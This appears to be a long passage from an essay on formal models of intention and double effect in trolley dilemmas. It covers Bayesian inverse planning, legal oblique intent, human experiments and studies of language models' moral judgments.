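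These answers are weak evidence that people consider the agent's intention, because someone who only counted expected deaths would give the same verdicts. The participants' other answers are more informative. When they thought the agent did not intend to kill the people on the side track, they also expected the agent to throw the second switch, so they seem to have judged the first throw as part of a plan.

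### What counts as foreseen

The model uses "foreseen" more narrowly than usual, because F is a single, optimistic outcome. Suppose there are two people on the side track and the second switch has a 40% chance of being broken. Throwing both switches has an expected utility of 1 - 0.4 × 2 - 0.10 = 0.10, which is better than doing nothing. If the switch works, the product of the outcome's utility and probability is 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it is broken, the product is -1.10 × 0.4 = -0.44. The first product is larger, so F is the outcome in which nobody dies. In the model's terms, the agent does not foresee the two deaths, despite knowing that there is a 40% chance of them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues defend using a single outcome by pointing to efficient planning algorithms, which plan only for likely states and replan if something else happens.

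The formula for F also has a flaw, though this is the present author's own observation, not one from the papers discussed here. The outcome it selects depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Suppose that six people are in danger and that the best available policy has a 90% chance of one death and a 10% chance of five. The agent wants as few deaths as possible, which an analyst can express by setting utility to either minus the number of deaths or the number of survivors.

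| Outcome | Probability | Utility, counting deaths | Product | Utility, counting survivors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dies | 0.9 | -1 | -0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Five die | 0.1 | -5 | -0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The second scale is the first plus 6, so both rank every policy in the same order and describe the same agent. But F is the outcome in which one person dies if the analyst counts survivors, and the outcome in which five die if the analyst counts deaths. Multiplying a negative utility by a small probability brings it closer to zero, so the formula can favour an unlikely disaster, and it would rank an impossible outcome higher still because the product would be 0.

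The results for the switch and loop cases still hold, because each policy there has only one possible outcome. For risky choices, the formula needs correcting. F could be defined as the most probable outcome, which is how Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe foreseen outcomes at one point, or as the possible outcome with the highest utility. Neither definition depends on where zero is set on the utility scale.

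### The problem of closeness

Under the removal test, the agent in the loop case can claim to have intended the hit but not the death, which is the problem of closeness again. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp open *Quinn on Double Effect* with a Talmudic maxim against this kind of defence: nobody can cut off a chicken's head and disclaim responsibility for its death.

Philosophers have devised many cases of this kind. Pruss (2020) mentions one from Bennett, in which someone bombs a city to make the civilians look dead. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a person who can stop an attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range and who claims to intend only to incapacitate him. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, someone follows instructions to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal they see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. The killer argues that they intended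 to kill a mammal, not a human being.

All three defences pass the removal test, because the civilians only have to look dead, the attacker only has to stop, and the killer would have shot any mammal. Stuchlik (2021) explains in *The Closeness Problem* that intentions can be so specific that an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm, so the doctrine of double effect fails to rule out many acts that seem clearly wrong. Its defenders seem to need a rule for which harms are too close to what the agent intends, which is very hard to state.

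In an influence diagram, the problem of closeness becomes a choice about which nodes to draw. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if one node stands for both the hit and the death in the loop case, the agent intended the death, because that node is what stops the trolley. They think this version suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But an analyst could also split the hit into two nodes, one for the man's body stopping the trolley and one for the trolley injuring him. The agent needs only the first, so the injury would be a side effect and the agent would intend no harm. The model would then give no basis for predicting different verdicts for loop and switch.

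The choice of nodes also matters in cases without harm. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, studying lowers a student's utility by 1, the good grades it produces add 10, and the job they lead to adds another 10. Their definition implies that the student intends the grades but not the job. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and the student would stop studying, so the grades alone form a minimal set. The job counts as intended only if the analyst adds a separate node for the sense of accomplishment from good grades.

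Pruss describes one strategy for dealing with closeness, which is to count intending something close enough to a harm as intending the harm. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper on the logic of intention, rejects as too strong the kind of rule under which an agent who believes two outcomes always occur together cannot intend only one of them. If that rule defined "close enough", the doctors in the gas story would intend to kill the sixth patient, since they know that making the gas will produce the fumes. Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, instead proposes using people's ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Most people would presumably say that steering a trolley into a man is killing him. Chappell's standard may well be right, but nobody could apply it using a diagram alone.

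Quinn's version of double effect fits the model better because it allows the hit to count as the intended harm. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues seem to take this view, since they suggest that an intention to harm could explain why the loop case is less permissible. Researchers testing the model should therefore ask about the hit rather than the death.

### Later versions of the test

Later authors have changed the test in several ways. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) found "removing" a node ambiguous and instead let the node take any value except the foreseen one. The version in Kleiman-Weiner's thesis refers to fixing nodes as well as removing them.

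Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. They use structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. In the loop case, for example, the man dies and the trolley stops if and only if the trolley hits him. An agent intends to affect a set of outcomes if some other action would have been at least as good once those outcomes were fixed at the values the chosen action produces. As before, the set must be minimal. If the hit in the loop case were guaranteed, doing nothing would score 5 - 1 = 4 and throwing the switch would score 3.95, so the agent intended the hit.

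In simple cases, removing an outcome and guaranteeing it give the same answer. Suppose an outcome is worth b and only the chosen action produces it. Removing the outcome subtracts b from the chosen action's score, while guaranteeing it adds b to the alternative's score, so the chosen action's lead shrinks by b either way.

The more important change is to the alternatives considered. The 2015 definition compares the agent's policy with every other policy, so it can miss some of the agent's reasons. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Daniel can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1 to run. He chooses the first, which scores 8, over the second, which scores 6. If the five schools were guaranteed whichever programme he chose, the second would score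 9 and he would switch to it. If the four clinics were guaranteed instead, he would keep the first. The definition therefore implies that Daniel intended to support the schools but not the clinics, although he cares equally about both.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this problem by comparing the action only with a reference set of alternatives. If the set contains only doing nothing, Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics, because he would still act if support for only one were guaranteed, but would do nothing if support for both were. The drawback is that someone has to choose the reference set, and the choice can change which outcomes count as intended. In their example, a person takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intends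 only to impress her.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition also replaces F. The intended value of an outcome is the one with the highest expected utility among those the agent considers possible. This avoids the problem with the zero point, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged. But the definition is still optimistic. It implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that the buyer hopes to win but doesn't really intend to.

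Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two further faults in this rule. It can imply that an agent intends an outcome the agent cannot influence, and it can miss the outcome that was the agent's actual reason for acting. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. The reward is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, but the algorithm cannot cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user falls asleep.

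Ward and colleagues correct this by attaching intentions to particular circumstances. An agent intends an outcome in the circumstances where guaranteeing it would make some other action just as good as the one it chose, again with nothing superfluous included. The algorithm then intends the user to watch when its recommendation affects whether they do, but not when the user is asleep. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone.

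None of these revisions solves the problem of closeness. If the man in the loop case were guaranteed to die but not guaranteed to be hit, the agent would still need to throw the switch, so his death still counts as unintended.

### Harm the agent knows will happen

The removal test also classifies some deaths as unintended even though most courts would hold the person who caused them responsible. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomber does not aim to kill the passengers but knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

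Ashton applied both the 2015 and the 2018 definitions to this case. In Ashton's version, the bomber owns the plane and could go shopping instead. The insurance payout is worth 100, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth a negative amount, k. Planting the bomb scores 100 + k, so the owner plants it as long as k is above -99. Without the deaths, planting it would score 100 against 1 for shopping, so the owner would still do it. Under both definitions, the owner intended to collect the insurance and did not intend to kill anyone.

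Like Foot's merchants, who sold oil they knew was poisonous, the owner can be a murderer without having intended the deaths. Double effect would not excuse the owner either, since an insurance payout is not a proportionate reason. A companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021), sets out how the law deals with such cases. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if the defendant knew it was virtually certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent, as opposed to direct intent. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have partly adopted, instead classes such a defendant as acting "knowingly", one level below acting on purpose.

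Ashton adds oblique intent to both formal definitions. An agent who directly intends some outcome also obliquely intends a separate side effect if its probability exceeds a high threshold, given either the action or the success of the agent's plan. The second option covers a case where a bomb placed on a plane for the insurance money has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive the flight, but they are certain to have died if the owner collects the insurance.

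The definition does not refer to the agent's utilities, so a court could apply it without knowing exactly what the agent wanted. It also implies that the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton admits is slightly strange. The companion paper mentions a harder case, in which a father throws his child from a burning building, knowing the fall will cause terrible injuries but the fire would be fatal. The lawyer J. C. Smith argued that a person cannot obliquely intend a result they are acting to avoid. Ashton notes that such examples begin to stray into double effect.

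Oblique intent solves the problem of the plane bomber, but it cannot separate means from side effects. The man's death is practically certain in both the switch and loop cases, so the agent obliquely intends it in both. The same is true of the sixth patient's death in the gas story. If the model counted every obliquely intended harm as intended, it would lose the distinction needed to explain why people judge the cases differently. Researchers who ask about intention face a similar risk, because a person or language model that uses "intend" in the legal sense could truthfully answer that the bystander in the switch case intended the man's death, while recognising that the rescue did not depend on it.

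## How intention is inferred from a choice and turned into a verdict

The removal test works only if an observer already knows what the agent values. In most trolley stories, the observer learns only that someone threw a switch. In the second half of their model, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore imagine an observer who considers many agents with different values, works out what each would do, and keeps only those who would have thrown the switch. If most of the remaining agents intended harm, the one in the story probably did too. Researchers call this inverse planning because the observer works backward from a choice to the mental states that would have led a rational agent to make it.

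### From the act to the motive

The observer's reasoning follows Bayes' rule:

P(I, D, N | A) = P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I) / P(A)

A is the observed act, I the agent's intention, D the agent's desires and N the norms the agent follows. The prior, P(D, N), is how common the observer thinks each combination of desires and norms is before seeing the act. P(I | D, N) comes from planning. The agent's desires and norms fix the utilities in the influence diagram, which yields a best policy and an intention. P(A | I) is the probability that an agent with that intention would perform the act. P(A) is how often agents of all kinds would perform it.

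P(A) has no simple formula, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues estimate the answer by rejection sampling, which has three steps:

1. Draw an agent's desires and norms at random from the prior.
2. Put them into the influence diagram, and find the agent's best policy and intention.
3. Keep the agent if that policy includes the observed act. Otherwise discard it and draw another.

Among the agents kept, the share who intended harm is the probability that the real agent did.

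As a simplified case, suppose that 5% of agents want whoever is on the side track dead and always send the trolley there. The other 95% mean well. They divert the trolley 98% of the time when that kills one person instead of five, but only 2% of the time, by mistake or for some unusual reason, when it kills five instead of one. The table covers 10,000 such agents.

| | Diverting from five to one | Diverting from one to five |
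|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents who divert | 500 | 500 |
| Well-meaning agents who divert | 9,310 | 190 |
| Share of diverters who want the deaths | 5% | 72% |

An observer learns almost nothing when an agent diverts from the five toward the one, because nearly everyone would do it. Diverting from the one toward the five is much more informative, because a harmful agent is 50 times as likely to do it as a well-meaning agent. The share of harmful agents among those who divert toward the five depends heavily on that ratio. It would be 34% if well-meaning agents did so 10% of the time.

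### What the observer assumes beforehand

The full model has a richer prior that includes two kinds of malice. There is a 10% chance that the agent wants as many people dead as possible. Otherwise, for each track independently, there is a 5% chance that the agent wants the people on it dead. The total probability that the agent wants the people on the side track dead is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%.

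Someone with a grudge against the man on the side track would divert the trolley toward him, but someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would usually leave it heading for the five. Diverting it from the five to the one is therefore mild evidence of good will.

The utility an agent gets from the people on a track surviving is:

D = n × k × e

Here n is the number of people, k is 1 if the agent wants them to live and -1 if the agent wants them dead, and e is random noise that stands for errors and unmodelled preferences. The noise explains why a well-meaning agent sometimes makes the worse choice.

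The prior also assigns a probability of 0.55 to the agent following a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. Otherwise, he counts as one person. These numbers come from fitting the model to one group of participants' answers, and other groups might need different ones. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, point out that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption, while others regard it as a duty.

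The present author calculated the following probabilities from this prior, assuming that e follows a standard exponential distribution and ignoring the small penalty for acting. Under these assumptions, a well-meaning agent diverts from m strangers to s strangers with probability m / (m + s), which is 5/6 for five to one and 1/6 for one to five. After the agent diverts from five to one, the probability of harmful intent falls from 14.5% to 8%. After the agent diverts from one to five, it rises to 49%. But if the one on the main track is the agent's brother, it rises only to 17%, because love for a brother would also explain the choice, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

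The same act changes what the observer believes about the agent's norms. The observer starts with a 55% probability that the agent values loved ones more. This rises to 78% when the agent saves a brother and five strangers die as a result, and falls to 29% when the agent kills a brother to save five strangers.

### From the motive to the verdict

The predicted share of people who permit the act is a weighted average of two scores, one for intention and one for lives:

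Permissibility = 0.8 × S(intention) + 0.2 × S(lives)

S(intention) = 1 / (1 + exp(-7 × (1 - p - 0.7)))

S(lives) = 1 / (1 + exp(-0.3 × Δ))

Here p is the probability that the agent intended harm, and Δ is the expected number of lives saved minus the number lost. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The intention score is 0.5 when p is 30% and falls steeply around that point as p rises, so moderate suspicion is enough to turn the verdict against the agent. The lives score is 0.5 when Δ is 0 and changes more gradually.

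In the switch case, with p at 5% and Δ at 4, the intention score is 0.85 and the lives score is 0.77, which together give a permissibility of about 0.84. For the agent who diverts from one person to five, with p at 72% and Δ at -4, those scores are 0.05 and 0.23, and permissibility is about 0.09.

The number of lives therefore affects the verdict directly through the lives score and indirectly through the intention score. It affects the intention score because a choice that causes more deaths than it prevents suggests a worse motive.

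### The experiment with eleven track layouts

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each story put either the agent's brother or one, two or five strangers on each track, and at least one track held a single person. This gave 11 configurations. In every story they analysed, the agent, Hank, threw the switch.

Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether what Hank did was morally permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to judge whether Hank probably believed that all lives should be valued equally or that only loved ones should be valued.

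People found the act more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. For a given number saved, they found killing Hank's brother less permissible than killing a stranger. They were most likely to say Hank meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley toward his brother. Even so, in every configuration, more people said he acted to save than to kill.

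The correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was 0.97. A reduced version fitted only the probability of wanting everyone dead (now 0.15), the probability of the loved-ones norm and the value of a brother. Its correlation was 0.95, so modeling separate grudges against the people on each track barely improves the fit.

These correlations are impressive but easy to overrate. The paper plots 39 average answers, and the model has nine parameters, five in its prior and weighting and four in the two scores. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose the parameter values after seeing the answers and did not test them on new stories. The paper also plots predictions from intention alone and from lives alone, but gives no correlation for either. When everyone on the tracks is a stranger, these two accounts are hard to tell apart, because harmful intent becomes more likely as the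 balance of lives gets worse. The stories about the brother separate them better, because someone who only counted lives would see no difference between killing a brother and killing a stranger.

Kleiman-Weiner's thesis provides the missing check with three studies covering 58 dilemmas. A revised model with four free parameters reached a correlation of 0.95. When Kleiman-Weiner repeatedly fitted the model to half the data and tested it on the other half, the correlation was still 0.94. A rival model that added up features of each story, such as the number of people on each track, reached only 0.71 despite having 96 parameters.

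One of the three studies was about doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The agent owned the train company, and in some stories equipment worth over $20 million stood on one of the tracks. When he diverted the trolley onto five people, saving one person and the equipment, the 245 participants tended to think he cared about the equipment, rather than that he wanted to save the one or kill the five. The equipment generally made his acts seem slightly less permissible. A selfish motive changed people's beliefs about the agent more than it changed their verdict on the act.

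### Applying the formula to the loop case

All 11 configurations used the layout of the switch case, in which the death on the side track is never a means of saving anyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues noted that earlier research had found the loop case less permissible than the switch case, but they did not calculate how large the difference should be. The thesis added the side-side track and the equipment, but did not fit the loop case either.

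I used the fitted formula to calculate a prediction for the loop case nevertheless. The agent must have intended the hit whatever their motive, because someone who wanted to save the five needed the man to be hit, and someone who wanted him dead also wanted the hit. If the hit counts as intended harm, p is therefore 1. The intention score drops to 0.01 and the lives score stays at 0.77, so the predicted permissibility is about 0.16, compared with 0.84 for the switch case.

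That gap of 68 percentage points is far larger than the gap people show in matched stories. Hauser and colleagues found a gap of 16 points between Ned and Oscar, and 56% of people permitted Ned's act. Two other studies of the loop case found no gap.

If only an intention to kill counts as harmful, p stays at 5% and the formula gives 0.84 in both cases, because the man's death is a side effect in both. This reading is closer to the experiment, where the question was whether Hank acted in order to kill. The model therefore predicts either an enormous effect or none, depending on how one resolves the problem of closeness. The two studies that found no difference fit the prediction of no effect, but the 16-point gap between Ned and Oscar fits neither prediction.

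The formula can produce a gap of 16 points in at least two ways. About a quarter of people might treat the hit as intended harm while the rest do not, or everyone might treat it as intended harm but give intention a weight of about 0.19 instead of 0.8. On the first explanation, people who condemn Ned should say that he intended harm, and people who find his act permissible should deny it. On the second, both groups should say that he intended harm. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking each participant both whether Ned intended the hit and whether his act was permissible.

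The weight of 0.8 may also fail to measure how strongly people object to harm intended as a means. An agent can intend harm either as an end, out of malice, or as a means to something good. In the 11 configurations, the probability of harmful intent rises only when the agent seems to want people dead, so the weight reflects how strongly people object to malice. The agent in the loop case bears the man no ill will, and nothing in the fitted data shows that people object equally strongly to using him as a means.

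The revised formula in the thesis does not solve this problem. It combines an intention part and a consequences part, and after some algebra it reduces to:

Permissibility = P(help) × (1 - P(harm)) / (1 + gap)

P(help) and P(harm) are the probabilities that the agent intended to help and to harm, and the gap is how much worse the expected outcome is than the best available one. If the hit counts as harm, P(harm) is 1 and permissibility is 0, however many lives the agent saves. The switch case scores 0.90 when P(help) is 0.95 and P(harm) is 0.05, so the predicted difference between switch and loop is even larger than under the 2015 formula.

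### Mikhail's structural rules

The legal scholar John Mikhail had already proposed that people apply something like double effect without being aware of it. He compares moral judgment to grammar, in which speakers follow rules they may be unable to state. On this account, people classify an act's effects as means, ends or side effects, and then apply fixed conditions to that classification.

The thesis lists Mikhail's conditions, which are close to the traditional Catholic ones but don't separately ban using a bad effect to produce a good one. A separate ban is unnecessary because an agent who uses a bad effect as a means also intends it.

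The rules and the revised formula agree on the switch and loop cases. The formula gives 1 if no better option exists and an observer is certain that the agent intended only to help, and 0 if the observer is certain that the agent intended harm. Kleiman-Weiner therefore describes the doctrine of double effect as a boundary case of the Bayesian model.

The two accounts differ when the evidence is uncertain or the numbers change. Mikhail's rules divide acts into permissible and impermissible, so they don't explain why approval falls steadily as more people die. They also can't explain the stories about the brother without an extra assumption. Diverting the trolley from one person to two fails the proportionality condition no matter who the one person is, yet people in the 2015 experiment were far more willing to permit it when that person was the agent's brother.

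A defender of the rules could reply that each person judges an act as either permissible or not, and that the percentages are only the share of people who reached each verdict. This also makes the loop results less puzzling, since some people may see the hit as an intended harm and others may not. But the defender would have to explain why people classify the same act differently.

### Assuming that the agent meant well

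Mikhail also pointed out a step that most theories of moral judgment skip. When someone throws a switch that saves five people and kills one, observers must decide that saving the five was the goal before they can call the death a side effect. The physical events don't settle this, because someone who wanted the one person dead would have thrown the same switch. Mikhail suggested that people assume the agent intended the good effect unless they learn otherwise, and called this a presumption of innocence.

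In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested the idea with two experiments on adults. The agent diverted a train from five people to one in one experiment, and from one person to five in the other. Some participants learned nothing about his intention, some learned that he intended the good effect, and some learned that he intended the bad one. All of them then said whether the act was permissible and whether he did it to save the people on the main track or to kill those on the side track. Each group had 51 to 60 people.

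| Diversion | What participants learned | Chose "to save" | Permitted the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to one | Nothing | 98% | 72% |
| Five to one | He intended the good effect | 98% | 78% |
| Five to one | He intended the bad effect | 33% | 49% |
| One to five | Nothing | 95% | 30% |
| One to five | He intended the good effect | 98% | 35% |
| One to five | He intended the bad effect | 18% | 18% |

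Participants who learned nothing about the agent's intention answered much like those who learned that it was good. The experiment with one person on the main track was meant to rule out another explanation, that people infer good intentions from the choice itself. With five people on the main track, someone who wanted as many deaths as possible would not divert the train, so diverting it suggests that the agent cares about lives. Diverting it from one person to five suggests the opposite, yet 95% of participants thought that the agent did so to save the one.

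This result challenges the Bayesian update. The worked example above gives a 72% chance of harmful intent for the same choice, and the fitted prior gives 49%, but only 5% of participants chose the harmful explanation. A defender of the model could assume that malice is rarer. If well-meaning agents divert toward the five 2% of the time, the prior chance of malice would have to be about one in 900 to match that 5%. Alternatively, people may suppose that the man on the main track matters to the agent, as a brother would.

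How a study asks about intention can also affect the answers. Levine and colleagues made participants choose one of two explanations, while Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about each intention separately. A participant who thought the agent wanted to save the one but was also willing to kill might choose "to save" in the first study and answer yes to both questions in the second.

A smaller prior would create a new problem for the 2015 formula. If p is only 5%, the formula predicts a permissibility of about 0.73 for diverting from one person to five, because it gives the intention score so much weight. Participants thought the agent meant well, but only 30% permitted the act, presumably because it led to four more deaths. The revised formula gives a much closer prediction of 0.18, because it divides by one plus the gap of four lives. It still makes the wrong prediction for the loop case,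 so its success seems to come from how it handles the number of lives rather than intention.

In the first of these experiments, two groups read about the same act done with different intentions, as in Thomson's examples. Trolley studies rarely make this comparison. Of those told that the agent intended to save the five, 78% permitted the act, compared with 49% of those told that he intended to kill the one. Many people's verdicts on the act therefore do depend on the agent's intention, contrary to what Thomson recommends. But about half of the second group still permitted the act, while the 2015 formula gives 0.16 for an agent who certainly intended harm. One reason may be that a third of that group later said the agent acted to save the five, despite what they had read.

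The experiment with one person on the main track gives weaker evidence, because few people permitted the act whatever the intention. Approval was 30% among those who learned nothing about the agent's intention and 18% among those who learned that the agent wanted the five dead, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Preschool children seem to make the same assumption about intentions. In a third experiment, a girl put up a gate that stopped a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sent it to eat another child's cookie. When the story did not mention her intention, 66% of the children said she did not make the one child sad on purpose, and 60% said she should have used the gate. When the story gave her a bad intention, the figures were 14% and 22%.

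Levine and colleagues see two differences between the presumption and the Knobe effect, with which it may seem to conflict. The Knobe effect is that people call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one. First, in stories that produce the effect, the agent announces that they do not care about the side effect, which is evidence of their attitude. Second, the effect is much weaker when the question is about the agent's intention than when it is about whether the agent acted "intentionally".

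### Weighing outcomes without intention

Some models predict verdicts from the value of the outcomes alone. Cohen and Ahn proposed in 2016 that people give each person or object a personal value and choose to save whichever side is worth more. They should decide faster when the difference in value is bigger. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* similarly uses people's valuations to predict what they choose in moral dilemmas and how long they take. It attributes similarities between cultures to shared valuations, and differences to how people turn those valuations into a decision.

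Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, thought that such a theory should consider how an act changes people's condition, as well as how much the people are worth. In one of their stories, a prime minister redirects a river to a tribe suffering from drought, and ten members of another tribe die of thirst. The number of deaths stayed the same across versions, but the number of people who benefited was 1, 5, 20 or 100. In some versions the beneficiaries would otherwise have died, and in others the water only made them healthier. Parallel stories involved animals and plants.

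The 432 participants whose answers were analysed rated the act as more justified when it helped more people. But saving lives rather than improving them made a much bigger difference, accounting for about 25% of the variation in ratings, compared with 6% for the number of people helped. The lives score in the 2015 formula could not distinguish saving lives from improving them, because it depends only on how many people live or die.

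To predict these ratings, Engelmann and Waldmann asked 250 other people to value the groups in each state, from dead to thriving, on a scale where one healthy chimpanzee was worth 1,000. They then added up the changes that each act caused. The totals explained 43% of the variation in average ratings across the 24 versions of the stories. The 2015 model explained much more, but its test was easier because Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted its parameters to the judgments they were explaining, while Engelmann and Waldmann took their values from people who had not judged the acts.

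In all of these stories, the harm was a side effect, and the prime minister explicitly did not want to hurt anyone. The results therefore show how people weigh outcomes when the agent's intention is fixed. Engelmann and Waldmann acknowledge that their model could be one part of a theory that includes other moral principles, and they suspect that the type of act and its causal structure also matter. They later published a computational model of such judgments in *How to weigh lives* (2022). *The role of causal representations in moral judgment* (Engelmann, 2022) also treats the value of expected consequences as a crucial input to permissibility.

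Another approach weighs moral duties against each other. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes a forager who could help a sick brother by stealing fish from a neighbour. The forager might feel that taking three of the neighbour's ten fish is right, because it speeds the brother's recovery without severely harming the neighbour. Trolley stories reveal little about such compromises because the agent can only divert the trolley or leave it on course. A model that weighs duties can include a duty not to use people, but someone has to add that duty and set its weight.

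A model that weighs only outcomes must give the same verdict for the loop case as for its boulder version, because one person dies and five live in both. It can therefore explain the two studies that found no difference, but not the 16-point gap between Ned and Oscar. It also can't explain why approval of the same diversion fell from 78% to 49% when participants learned that the agent wanted the man dead. Waldmann and Dieterich's account, in which people focus on whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victim, has difficulty explaining the same two results, because all these agents act on a train.

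## Experiments on language models that vary only the role of the harm

Two projects at Stanford University used many stories to test whether language models judge an act differently when the harm is a means rather than a side effect. In the first, no model clearly preferred harm as a side effect. In the second, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both judged acts less permissible when the harm was a means. Both projects used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current models.

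### Published stories with tagged factors

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave language models stories from earlier psychology experiments on people. The collection's 62 moral stories come from four papers and include trolley stories by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and the train and bus stories by Waldmann and Dieterich. For each story, 25 people in the US and UK answered yes or no to whether the act was permissible. Over 60% said yes to 23 of the stories, under 40% said yes to 10, and between 40% and 60% said yes to the other 29.

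The stories carry tags for five factors:

- whether the harm is a means or a side effect
- whether the agent uses personal force
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether the agent benefits
- whether the agent acts on the threat or on the victim

The psychologists who wrote the stories had built these factors into them, so Nie and colleagues took the moral tags from the original papers.

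The study tested a range of models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. For the older models, it compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. For chat models, it asked for an answer directly. The answer never changed across ten repeats on a few stories, so the study collected one answer per story. It counted yes as 1, no as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5.

### The average marginal component effect

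The stories came from different experiments, so Nie and colleagues compared averages over the whole set instead of comparing matched pairs. They used the average marginal component effect, which is the average answer for stories that have an attribute minus the average for stories that lack it. For the role of the harm:

AMCE = average answer to side-effect stories - average answer to means stories

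If 70% of answers are yes when the harm is a side effect and 50% are yes when it is a means, the effect is 0.20. An effect of 0 indicates no preference.

Researchers usually apply this statistic to cases whose features they have assigned at random, so that other features balance out. Without random assignment, it can be misleading. Suppose that someone ignores the role of the harm completely but dislikes personal force, and judges these eight invented stories:

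| Role of the harm | Personal force | Number of stories | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | No | 3 | 80% |
| Side effect | Yes | 1 | 40% |
| Means | No | 1 | 80% |
| Means | Yes | 3 | 40% |

The averages are 70% for side effects and 50% for means, so the effect is again 0.20, even though the role of the harm made no difference to any answer. The same problem can also hide a real preference, for instance if the side-effect stories involve more deaths.

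Two pairs from the collection show how much a difference in personal force could matter. In a pair about a burning building, the harm is a means and involves personal force in one version, and is a side effect without personal force in the other. People's average ratings in the original experiment were 3.40 for the means and 5.28 for the side effect. In Waldmann and Dieterich's pair about a train and two buses, the agent diverts the train in both versions, and the averages were 4.74 for the means and 4.85 for the side effect.

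Nie and colleagues argue that if stories come from many papers with different aims, their features should be close to random. They concede that their choice of papers may have biased the estimates. The argument is weaker for the moral stories, which came from only four papers.

### What the first project found

No model showed a clear preference for harm as a side effect, but some responded to other factors. ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 were much more likely than the other models to permit harm that would have happened anyway. ChatGPT and GPT-4, like people, were less likely to permit harm that involved personal force.

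However, the collection was probably too small to reveal a means effect of the size people show. In a related test, Nie and colleagues used 48 passages tagged for the role of the harm, 30 of one kind and 18 of the other. If each passage came from a different story, and a chat model gave one answer per story and said yes to about half of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly 29 percentage points on either side of the estimated effect. A model with the 16-point gap that people showed between Ned and Oscar would therefore usually have shown no clear preference. A study would need about 140 unrelated stories of each kind, with a single yes-or-no answer to each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

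Some of the older models may not have recognised the distinction. In a related test, Nie and colleagues gave three GPT-3-family models a few worked examples and asked them to label each passage as describing a means or a side effect. The most advanced of the three, an early version of GPT-3.5, was right 57.9% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 62.5%. The same model scored 86% when labelling whether the agent acted on the threat or on the victim. Nie and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-4 or Claude.

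For the larger models, they suggest another explanation. They asked the models to explain some of the verdicts that differed from people's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, did not misstate the facts in any of the ten moral stories checked for each. But both, like Claude, seemed to follow the same principles whatever the circumstances, and often favoured doing nothing. If a model already judges a harmful act impermissible when the harm is a side effect, making the harm a means cannot lower its verdict further.

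GPT-4's answers were closest to people's overall, but they matched on only 42% of the moral stories when an even split counted as a third possible answer. Answering "not sure" every time would have matched on 47%.

### Stories built from causal graphs

For the second project, Fränken and colleagues created a benchmark called OffTheRails. They first chose the causal structure, using a chain when the harm was a means and a common cause when it was a side effect, and then GPT-4 wrote stories to fit it. In a common-cause story, the good would still happen if something blocked the harm.

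The benchmark also varies two other factors. In one story, an architect named Noor can improve a city park by renovating it, but residents will temporarily be unable to use it.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the harm | The good requires the harm | The harm accompanies the good |
| Evitability | Without Noor's renovation, residents would keep the use of the park | They would lose it anyway because of a city mandate for construction |
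| Action | Noor renovates the park | Noor does not stop a colleague from renovating it |

Combining the three factors gives eight conditions. With 50 scenarios, the benchmark contains 400 stories.

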